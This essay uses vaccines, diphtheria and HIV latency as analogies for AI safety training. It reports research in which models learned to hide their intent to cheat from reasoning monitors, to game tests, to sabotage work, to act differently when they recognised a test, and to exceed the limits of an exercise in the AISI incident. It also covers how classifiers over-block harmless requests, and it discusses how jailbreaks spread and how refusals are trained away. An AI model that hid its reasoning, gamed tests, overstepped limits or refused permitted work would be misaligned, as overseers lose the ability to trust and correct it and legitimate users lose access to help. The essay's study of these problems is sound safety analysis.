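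Marek's disease may also be unusual. Bull and Antia find no major increase in the virulence of human pathogens after almost a century of vaccination. Many human vaccines block infection, and in many human diseases death does little to limit spread. If an infection kills one patient in a thousand, even a tenfold increase in deaths shortens the average infection by less than 1%, so preventing those deaths would give deadlier strains very little advantage. Chickens live short lives in crowded sheds where nearly every bird is vaccinated, and the dust stays infectious after the bird that shed it has died.

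### How diphtheria became milder

Vaccines against toxins provide the main evidence against the hypothesis. The diphtheria vaccine produces antibodies to the toxin that causes most of the illness, but they do not attack the bacterium. *Epidemiological and evolutionary consequences of periodicity in treatment coverage* groups it with the Marek's vaccine because both reduce the harm from an infection without preventing it. Gandon and co-workers' model would therefore predict that the bacterium becomes more virulent.

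Soubeyrand and Plotkin objected in 2002 that the model's prediction had not come true. *Microbial evolution (Communication arising)* (2002), a reply from the model's defenders, summarises their point that widespread vaccination against the diphtheria and whooping cough toxins had made severe disease rarer. Soubeyrand and Plotkin accepted that the vaccines removed the disadvantage to the bacteria of killing their hosts. But they argued that making the toxin still used up the bacteria's resources, which would help natural selection to eliminate the strains that made it.

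The best evidence comes from Romania, which gave more than 30 million doses of diphtheria vaccine between 1958 and 1972. Guiso, Soubeyrand and Macina (2022) report in *Can vaccines control bacterial virulence and pathogenicity?* that the share of people with immunity rose from 60% to 97%. About 90% of the diphtheria bacteria that laboratories examined at the start could make the toxin, but fewer than 5% could by 1972. Toxin-producing strains disappeared a few years after the disease, as one would expect if vaccination was gradually selecting against them.

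The toxin kills human cells and releases iron that the bacteria need. Antibodies block that benefit, but the bacteria still use energy and protein to make the toxin, so bacteria that don't make it do better. One of the three researchers works for Sanofi, a vaccine manufacturer, but bias would not easily explain the figures on strains.

Blocking illness therefore seems to favour worse strains if the harmful trait remains useful to the pathogen, and milder ones if it does not. In Marek's disease, lethal strains can spread well once vaccination keeps their hosts alive. In diphtheria, vaccination makes the toxin useless to the bacterium, so producing it becomes a burden.

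The evidence from whooping cough is less clear. The acellular vaccine targets several proteins, including the main toxin and pertactin, which helps the bacterium attach to cells. Strains without pertactin have become more common where the vaccine is widely used, and an American study found that vaccinated patients had 2.7 times the odds of carrying one. This looks like escape from vaccine immunity. Strains without the toxin remain rare in laboratory collections, but Guiso and colleagues point out that most samples come from people ill enough to see a doctor. A strain that causes few symptoms could be spreading without anyone collecting it.

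### Selection within training

A similar effect in AI would require behaviours, models or attacks to vary, and successful variants to carry over into later ones. Success must also depend on what evaluators can see. A model that misbehaves in tests gains no users and has no successors, much as a strain that kills its host too quickly infects nobody else. Training that hid the behaviour but left its cause would remove that disadvantage.

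Training partly meets these conditions. The model tries many responses, and each adjustment to the weights makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The changes persist, which resembles inheritance, but only one model is changing, and the training procedure calculates each adjustment rather than relying on random mutation. If evaluators score only what they can see, an adjustment that makes misbehaviour harder to notice can raise the score as much as one that prevents it.

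Suppose a model gains G in reward by cheating on a task and loses P if a monitor catches it, which happens with probability d. Cheating raises the model's expected reward whenever d is less than G/P. If G is 1 and P is 4, training discourages methods of cheating that the monitor catches more than a quarter of the time and still rewards those it catches less often. Raising P to 20 lowers the limit to 5%, but training would still reward a method that the monitor catches 1% of the time.

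In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI observed this kind of concealment in a model they trained on programming tasks, where it could cheat by making the tests pass without solving the problem. The model wrote out its reasoning before acting and often stated that it was going to cheat, so a second model could catch it by reading the reasoning. When the researchers penalised the model for such thoughts, it learned to cheat without writing down its intention.

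The penalty had removed a warning sign while leaving much of the problem in place. Similarly, a doctor who treats every fever can't rely on temperature to detect infection. Developers can also remove a warning sign by accident. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in a heading of *Anthropic Risk Report*, his commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, that the company exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot". This makes innocent-looking reasoning less reassuring, though it doesn't prove that the models learned to hide anything.

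Developers could also repair the tasks so that cheating earns no reward. G in the formula would then be zero, and cheating would bring no benefit however well it was hidden. This is the closest counterpart to diphtheria, where the vaccine took away the benefit of the toxin. Repairing the tasks is harder than adding a penalty, because developers have to find the flaws before the model does.

### Selection between models

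Developers also compare models from different stages or methods of training, release the ones that test well, and build the next generation from those models' weights, data and techniques. How much this selection favours hidden faults depends on what developers do with the models that fail.

Training models against a test can create more hidden faults, whereas using the test only to discard models slightly raises the share that have one. In a hypothetical group of a hundred candidate models, seventy are sound, twenty-five have a fault that the tests reveal and five have a fault that the tests miss. If the developer discards the twenty-five, the share with a hidden fault rises from 5% to about 7%, though there are still only five such models. If the developer instead retrains the twenty-five until they pass, and this hides the fault in five of them and removes it from the rest, ten models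 will have hidden faults.

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, explored selection over many generations. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has two numbers attached. One is how well it scores on an alignment test, and the other is how much good or harm it does in the world. A belief that scores well but does harm counts as deceptive. In the basic version, the share of beliefs that start out deceptive is

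1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

where ρ is the correlation between the two numbers. The share is 25% if the test score is unrelated to real value, about 10% if the correlation is 0.8, and zero if the test is perfect.

In the simulation, models with higher test scores left more copies in the next generation. When the score was unrelated to real value, the final share of deceptive beliefs averaged about 35%, because selection removed beliefs that scored badly and kept those that scored well, whether or not they were harmful. When the test was perfect, no deceptive beliefs survived. Stronger selection made the population settle faster but hardly changed how deceptive it became, so the quality of the test mattered much more than how strictly developers applied it.

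In a later version, Eicher drew beliefs from beneficial, neutral and deceptive groups. When 10% came from the deceptive group, 32% of the final population's beliefs were deceptive. The two figures measure different things, because the second also counts beliefs from the other groups that score well and do harm. Eicher then let new beliefs replace old ones at random, as further training might. Under the strongest selection, the average test score rose from 0.70 to 0.96, while the average real value stayed slightly below zero.

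Eicher also tried to reduce the deception. Rewriting the tests to target common deceptive beliefs worsened the average real value when done on its own. Steadily improving the evaluators' ability to tell good from harmful reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points, but it also lowered test scores, which a company might be reluctant to accept. Combining both measures with random changes in belief reduced the share by 8.7 points without lowering scores.

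The simulation shows only that repeated selection on an imperfect score preserves whatever the score misses. It doesn't test the imperfect-vaccine hypothesis, because it has no step in which safety training suppresses a visible fault. It also contains no language models. Its beliefs are separate items whose effects add up, its evaluators are all alike, and harm has no consequences unless the test detects it. Real developers choose between far fewer models and can examine them in more than one way, so the effect may be weaker in practice.

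### Selection between attacks

Variation and inheritance are easiest to see in attacks on models. People copy jailbreaks that work, alter them when developers block them, and abandon those that fail. Companies also watch for misuse and close accounts, so inconspicuous attacks should last longer than obvious ones.

Here the attacks evolve rather than the model, and the result is closer to escape than to greater virulence. A virus that escapes a vaccine has an advantage only in vaccinated hosts. Similarly, a cleverer jailbreak helps only against a model that has learned to refuse, because one without safety training would have answered the plain request. Users' choice of attacks is therefore a reason for developers to keep updating their defences, as vaccine makers do for influenza, but little reason to think that safety training makes models themselves more dangerous.

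### Misbehaviour that tests miss

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and then begun to misbehave more broadly, including by sabotaging work. They gave it ordinary safety training based on chat conversations. Afterwards, it behaved well in tests that resembled chats but continued to misbehave in agentic tasks, which the training hadn't covered.

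The sleeper agent experiment of 2024 showed that a planted fault could survive safety training. In one part of it, the researchers searched for prompts that made a model misbehave and trained it to behave well on them. The model became better at recognising its real trigger, so it looked safe on the testers' prompts but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared. Because the researchers planted the fault, the experiment doesn't show how often such faults arise.

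In both cases the surviving misbehaviour was hidden, but there is no sign that suppression had made it worse. Testing for that would mean removing the suppression and comparing the model with its earlier self, much as Read and colleagues measured how deadly each strain was in unvaccinated birds. In the GPT-2 experiment on toxic text, undoing the effect of training returned toxicity to almost exactly its original level, so the underlying tendency had not grown. That experiment used one round of training on a small, old model, and nobody seems to have made the same measurement over several generations of models.

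A health service that tests only people with a cough will miss symptomless carriers, however accurate its test is. Similarly, a developer who examines only chat conversations will miss misbehaviour that appears only in other kinds of work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes misbehaviour found in an agentic test. UK AISI had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the limits of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

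Wider testing helps only if the fault leaves a trace. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 records of cyber tests for cases in which Claude had entered real computer systems, and found three. A fourth case, from January 2026, was in a set of records the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. This wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

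The misconduct in the fourth case was plain once someone looked, so the case was less like a symptomless carrier than like a patient with symptoms whom nobody had examined. The wider search was therefore a sensible response, and its result is reassuring about break-ins of this kind. The search would not reveal a model that behaved well in every recorded test because it recognised the tests.

### Awareness of being tested

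In 2025, Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across a wide range of tests. But the model's written reasoning often included statements that it might be in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. Part of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use.

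A clean test result can be almost useless as evidence if a faulty model can recognise that it is being tested. Suppose that there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden fault, and that a sound model passes a set of tests 99% of the time. If a faulty model recognises the tests and passes them 90% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of a fault only to 9.2%. If a faulty model doesn't recognise them and passes 10% of the time, a pass lowers it to 1.1%. Developers see the same pass in both cases, so they can't tell how strong the evidence is without knowing how a faulty model would have behaved.

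This uncertainty affects official assessments of risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that companies report scores on various alignment tests but that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges much of this and distinguishes known misalignment from misalignment that might be present, everywhere or only in certain contexts, without anyone having noticed. It lists as limitations that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find, and more harmful, than the company expects.

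Anthropic nevertheless judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that the company had earlier rated it "very low". METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

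Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, the models' good behaviour in tests adds little to the case for low risk. A case that depends on limited capabilities will also weaken as models become more capable, even if they behave just as well.

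### Training that carries over

Safety training sometimes reduces misbehaviour in conditions it didn't cover. Schoen and colleagues found an improvement on tests that differed from the training situations, so the model had not simply memorised the right answers. The model's awareness of being tested makes the size of the improvement uncertain, but it doesn't show that there was none. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 to recover from harmful openings, it also became more resistant to attack strings that weren't in the training examples.

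MacDiarmid and colleagues also found ways to prevent the broader misconduct in their experiment. Safety training worked better when it covered more kinds of situations than chats alone. Inoculation prompting and preventing the model from cheating also helped. Wider training leaves fewer situations in which misbehaviour can persist, and preventing the cheating removes the reward that had sustained it.

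These successes suggest that developers can suppress visible misbehaviour without causing hidden misbehaviour. Hidden misbehaviour is more likely when training covers a narrow range of situations and the misbehaviour still earns a reward, and developers can change both. They can also reserve some tests that they never train against, as a health service might test a random sample of people without symptoms. If the model couldn't tell that it was being tested, a fall in misbehaviour on those tests would be better evidence of real improvement than the same fall on tests that guided the training.

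## Where the analogy breaks

An analogy can support one inference and fail for another, so each inference from vaccines to safety training needs its own test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) uses an example from the philosopher Achinstein to show why counting resemblances is not enough. Sameness of colour among swans resembles sameness of length among lines, in that two things that each match a third also match each other. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody would conclude that lines of the same length do too, because the resemblance has nothing to do with why swans gather.

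A better test begins by sorting features into those that both sides share, those known to differ, and those known on one side but undecided on the other. Keynes called these the positive, negative and neutral analogies. An inference proposes that an undecided feature holds on both sides. Mary Hesse required that this feature be causally linked to the shared ones and that the two sides have no known essential difference. Physicists once reasoned about heat as if it were a fluid. By Hesse's standard, the analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

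Hesse's rule is too strict if it ignores the analogy's purpose, since a square and a cube differ in essential ways, yet facts about one often suggest facts about the other. Bartha's later version requires identifying what connects the shared features to the inferred feature in the familiar case, and judging whether the same connection could hold in the new case. A difference between the cases counts against the inference only if it breaks that connection.

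The inference that risk builds up over repeated attempts carries over to AI models. With a leaky vaccine, risk accumulates because each exposure brings a fresh chance of infection, and escaping one exposure doesn't make the next safer. A model that picks its words partly at random also has a fresh chance of failing at each attempt, and its weights don't change between attempts. The inference may fit models even better than people, because a person who fights off a virus can gain some immunity.

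Passing the test still proves little by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes analogies that make a conclusion more probable from those that only make it worth investigating. The vaccine analogy is mostly the second kind. It gave researchers a reason to count successes over many attempts, but they could learn how leaky a model was only from the counts.

### Copies of one model

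A vaccine trial can predict how often the vaccine will fail in a large population because each person has a separate immune system. If the vaccine fails in 1% of volunteers, it will probably fail in about 10,000 of the next million recipients. But copies of a model have the same weights, so a jailbreak that works on one will usually work on every other copy with the same safeguards.

Suppose a company runs a million copies of a model, and there is a 1% chance that someone has found a jailbreak that works on all of them. The expected number of vulnerable copies is 10,000, the same as for a vaccine that fails in 1% of a million people. But the actual number is either zero or a million. Any inference that treats the copies as independent therefore fails, including the inference that a failure will stay small because most copies are protected.

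The meaning of "all-or-nothing" also changes with the choice of host:

| Host | All-or-nothing protection | An attacker's way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The model always refuses some harmful requests and always answers others | Reword the request |
| Model | Some models resist every attack and others resist none | Use another model |
| Running copy | Some copies of a model resist and others don't, because their safeguards differ | Get access to a less protected copy |

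The same test results can suggest leaky or nearly all-or-nothing protection, depending on what counts as the host. In the tests for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, two of four models held up and two broke easily, which looks close to all-or-nothing if each model is a host. Within any one model, the protection might still vary from request to request.

Copies with identical weights can also differ greatly in protection. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on the same day with the same underlying model, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

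A single bypass can have large consequences. Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. After learning of this, the US government imposed export controls barring foreign nationals from using either model on 12 June 2026, three days after the release. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

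The suspension resulted from a legal order and doesn't show that the technique was dangerous. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It objected to the order, arguing that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company was defending its own product, but its objection is plausible because UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested by the end of 2025.

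Shared weights and safeguards also help the defender. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and it covered every user of Fable 5 when access returned on 1 July. A health service that improved a vaccine would have to find and revaccinate each person. Developers of downloadable models lose this advantage because they can't patch weights that other people host, as UK AISI points out.

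### Attackers who choose

In most vaccine trials, volunteers are exposed by chance. Edlefsen notes that some will have several exposures and others none, and that researchers usually can't tell which. Random assignment makes the vaccine and placebo groups similar on average, and weak protection doesn't make a volunteer more likely to be exposed. The measured efficacy is therefore a fair forecast for other people with a similar pattern of exposure.

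People who attack a model look for its weaknesses. Suppose that any of 1,000 requests would give an attacker what they want, and that the model always refuses 990 of them and always answers the other ten. Average protection is 99%, so one random request has a 1% chance of success. An attacker who works through the list in random order has an even chance of success by the 67th request and needs 91 on average. If the attacker already knows one of the ten requests that the model answers, they need only that one.

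Suppose the first attacker tells 99 others what worked. Together, the hundred attackers need about 190 attempts, fewer than two each. The 99% figure was accurate for the requests but useless for predicting these attackers' success. Measuring success over many attempts has the same limitation, because the measurement covers one attack procedure and attackers can change theirs.

Sharing jailbreaks makes a large practical difference. In the two tests that UK AISI compared, an expert broke the earlier system in ten minutes by finding and applying a weakness that was already public. Breaking the later system took over seven hours and required a new jailbreak. The system answered some other malicious requests without a jailbreak.

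Anthropic is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill and effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. By the last criterion, a jailbreak becomes more serious when someone posts it online, even though the model and the method haven't changed. Vaccine efficacy has no such term, because a virus doesn't infect poorly protected people more easily when others know who they are.

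Attackers can also choose between models. The subtitle of FAR.AI's leaderboard, that frontier AI is "only as safe as its weakest model", is true only when the weakest model can do what the attacker needs. If it can't, its poor safeguards matter less, which is why the first item on Anthropic's scale is important.

An attacker's purpose also limits which requests are useful. In the example above, every request served the same end. If the ten unprotected requests were about picking locks, they would not help someone make a pathogen. Developers can also search for weaknesses. Anthropic set up a programme for outside researchers to report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, in the hope of fixing serious ones before criminals find them.

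Some AI failures arise much as infections do. An AI agent that handles refunds receives whatever cases customers bring, and most customers aren't trying to make it misbehave. Its average failure rate on a realistic sample of cases is a reasonable forecast of how often it will fail in that job. The difference in exposure therefore undermines forecasts of deliberate misuse much more than forecasts of accidents.

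### Harm without spread

Vaccination can protect unvaccinated people through herd immunity, because an outbreak dies out once each case infects fewer than one other person on average. With an R0 of 3 and a vaccine that blocks infection completely, the threshold is vaccinating two-thirds of people.

High vaccine coverage can protect even unvaccinated people because it breaks chains of infection. Wide coverage of safety training doesn't protect everyone in the same way, because a person acting alone can go straight to an unsafe model. If 95 of 100 available models refuse every harmful request, someone who wants help with a weapon can still use one of the other five.

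Safeguards on an AI model are more like tetanus vaccination than measles vaccination. People catch tetanus from bacterial spores in the environment, usually through a wound, and don't pass it to each other, so the vaccine works very well for those who have it but doesn't protect anyone else. A model's safeguards can likewise reduce misuse of that model without making any other model safer. Herd immunity becomes relevant only when something passes between systems, as when AI agents continue unsafe work that other agents started.

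Harm can also add up differently. Health officials count cases because the total harm of most diseases rises roughly in line with the number of cases, so a vaccine that prevents 999 of every 1,000 cases prevents nearly all of the harm. A safeguard that stopped 999 of every 1,000 attempts at petty fraud would be about as useful. But if one successful request could help someone kill thousands of people, the one that got through might do more damage than the other 999 would have done combined. People disagree about how often a single answer could be enough. OpenAI, for example, expects biological attackers to need sustained help.

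Safeguards on a few leading models can still benefit people who never use those models. UK AISI describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between a dangerous capability appearing in a well-protected model and becoming cheaply available elsewhere. The delay is temporary because the cost of building a model with any given ability tends to fall. Herd immunity protects people without any effort on their part, but the buffer's usefulness depends on how well defenders use the time to repair software or prepare other countermeasures.

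### A capability learned during training

A pathogen comes from outside the body and is of no use to it, so preventing more infections is better for the patient, apart from the vaccine's side effects and cost. A language model acquires its harmful capabilities in pretraining along with its useful ones, and they are often the same capabilities.

We can't infer from the vaccine analogy that a more complete block is always better, because trusted users can make good use of a dangerous capability, whereas patients gain nothing from catching polio. For example, Anthropic gave its partners Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards because they wanted the hacking skills that the safeguards on Fable 5 restrict.

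Anthropic gives its classifiers a wide safety margin, so a jailbreak that gets slightly past one is still unlikely to reach anything dangerous. But because of that margin, the classifiers also block harmless requests from ordinary users. The classifier added in June flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

When misuse is rare, a small gain in protection can block many more legitimate requests. Suppose a million requests about computer security include 1,000 harmful ones. A classifier that catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest stops 990 harmful requests and about 50,000 legitimate ones. A stricter version that catches 99.9% but wrongly blocks 15% stops nine more harmful requests and about 100,000 more legitimate ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what those nine harmful requests would have led to.

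Vaccine efficacy counts only prevented cases, so a similar figure for a safeguard would leave out most of the trade-off between preventing misbehaviour and refusing harmless requests. Such refusals resemble an allergy, in which the immune system reacts to something harmless. Developers need to report these refusals as well as the misbehaviour that gets through, because a model could achieve perfect protection by refusing everything.

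### Deliberate removal

Vaccinated people normally want their protection to last and have no practical way to give it up. A stem-cell transplant can destroy immunity, but only as a side effect. Someone who downloads a model, however, may want its refusals gone. UK AISI reports that basic techniques can remove them cheaply, and that the same person can disable any separate monitoring. Its experts broke open-weight models about as fast as the less well defended closed models.

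Trial efficacy helps predict how well a vaccine will work in the clinic partly because nobody undoes the vaccination. Someone who downloads a model, however, can retrain it to remove its refusals. If the developer measured a refusal rate of 99.9% before release, that figure won't apply to the retrained copy. Making the refusals ten times as reliable wouldn't help either if the owner could still remove them with the same small effort.

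A more relevant measurement for such models is how much data, skill and computation an attacker needs to restore the harmful behaviour. Vaccine researchers have no reason to measure anything similar. Pre-release tests remain informative for models that stay on a company's servers, as long as nobody steals the weights. But UK AISI warns that letting customers fine-tune a model can introduce weaknesses that are hard to repair.

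### HIV under treatment

A safety-trained model may be more like a patient being treated for a lasting infection, such as HIV, than a vaccinated person. The harmful capability is already in the model when safety training begins, and it can return if someone removes that training.

HIV inserts its genes into the DNA of certain immune cells. Antiretroviral therapy, a combination of drugs, stops the virus from spreading to new cells and keeps the immune system from failing. But *Enhanced HIV-1 Control After Antibody Therapy is Associated with Autologous Antibodies* (Fumagalli, Kaczynska and colleagues, 2025) explains that the virus survives in a "latent reservoir" of long-lived cells. These cells make too little viral material to die from it or to provoke a strong immune response, yet some can restart the infection if treatment stops.

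HIV researchers therefore distinguish between controlling the virus and eliminating it. *HIV Reactivation from Latency after Treatment Interruption* gives estimates of between one million and 60 million cells in the reservoir, so elimination would mean shrinking it at least a millionfold. According to Fumagalli and colleagues, the part of the reservoir with intact viral genes shrinks quickly at first under standard treatment and then halves about every four and a half years. Even if the decline never slowed further, a millionfold reduction at that rate would take about 90 years.

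When people with HIV stop treatment, the virus usually comes back within weeks. In *Therapeutic Vaccine in Chronically HIV-1-Infected Patients*, the virus rebounded in all 32 people who stopped, and was first detectable after a median of two weeks. Among ten people in *Evaluating lncRNA Expression Patterns during HIV-1 Treatment Interruption*, the median time to rebound was 21 days (range 15 to 36). Fumagalli and colleagues analysed a trial of people who had begun treatment early in their infection. In its control group, the virus returned after 4.6 weeks on average, but it was still undetectable in 2 of 32 people after 96 weeks.

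People who control the virus without treatment tend to have very small reservoirs, but a small reservoir does not guarantee control. *Rapid viral rebound after analytical treatment interruption* describes patients with very small reservoirs and hardly any viral activity whose virus still came back quickly.

HIV treatment is a better analogy than vaccination for some findings about models. A treated patient can have no detectable virus in the blood and still carry a reservoir of dormant virus, much as a model can pass every behavioural test and keep the capability. HIV researchers check for remaining virus by stopping treatment under medical supervision and watching whether the virus returns. Similarly, AI researchers retrain a model and see whether the harmful answers return.

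It also passes Bartha's test for one important inference, that something which survives suppression can return when the suppression ends. *Predictions of time to HIV viral rebound following ART suspension* models rebound on the assumption that latent cells drive it by becoming active. In AI models, the surviving weights play the same role. For example, retraining on Wikipedia text restored a circuit-broken model's knowledge of dangerous biology.

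Reservoirs are hard to measure in both cases. Fumagalli and colleagues identified 33 intact viral clones in the reservoirs of nine people in the control group, and only two of the clones matched the virus that later returned. A developer who uses a fixed list of questions to check for surviving knowledge could likewise miss the part an attacker would restore.

HIV rebound times can't be used to predict how long a model's refusals will last. Once treatment stops, latent HIV reactivates at random, about every five to eight days on average, and then multiplies. If reactivation happens every six days and its frequency is proportional to the size of the reservoir of latently infected cells, shrinking the reservoir sixtyfold would extend the average wait to about a year. A suppressed capability needs a suitable prompt or further training to become active. It doesn't reactivate at random or multiply,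 and a successful jailbreak leaves the model's weights unchanged.

Patients also have to keep taking antiretroviral drugs, whereas safety fine-tuning changes a model's weights once, and the change lasts until someone alters the weights again. Filters around a model are more like the drugs, because they have to check every request and the model's underlying behaviour returns as soon as the operator turns them off.

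Patients' immune systems may also control the virus after treatment stops, but a model has no such second defence once someone has trained away its refusals. In the same trial, people in the other group received one or two doses of two long-acting antibodies as they stopped treatment. Seven of the 29 who followed the protocol kept the virus at low levels for more than 96 weeks, compared with 2 of 32 in the control group. Their intact reservoirs also shrank unusually fast, halving in about eight months. Fumagalli and colleagues found that people whose own antibodies already worked against their virus controlled it for longer.

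The HIV comparison shares two faults with the vaccine comparison. Researchers would eliminate the HIV reservoir if they could, whereas much of what a model's safeguards suppress is useful. Treatment that keeps HIV undetectable prevents sexual transmission, but a model that refuses every harmful request can still pass on skills through harmless answers.

Latent infection describes a hidden propensity, such as the sleeper agent's, better than it describes a capability, because a propensity can cause harm without an attacker. But the sleeper agent's trigger was a fixed condition, so the behaviour would not have become more likely over time unless the prompts changed.
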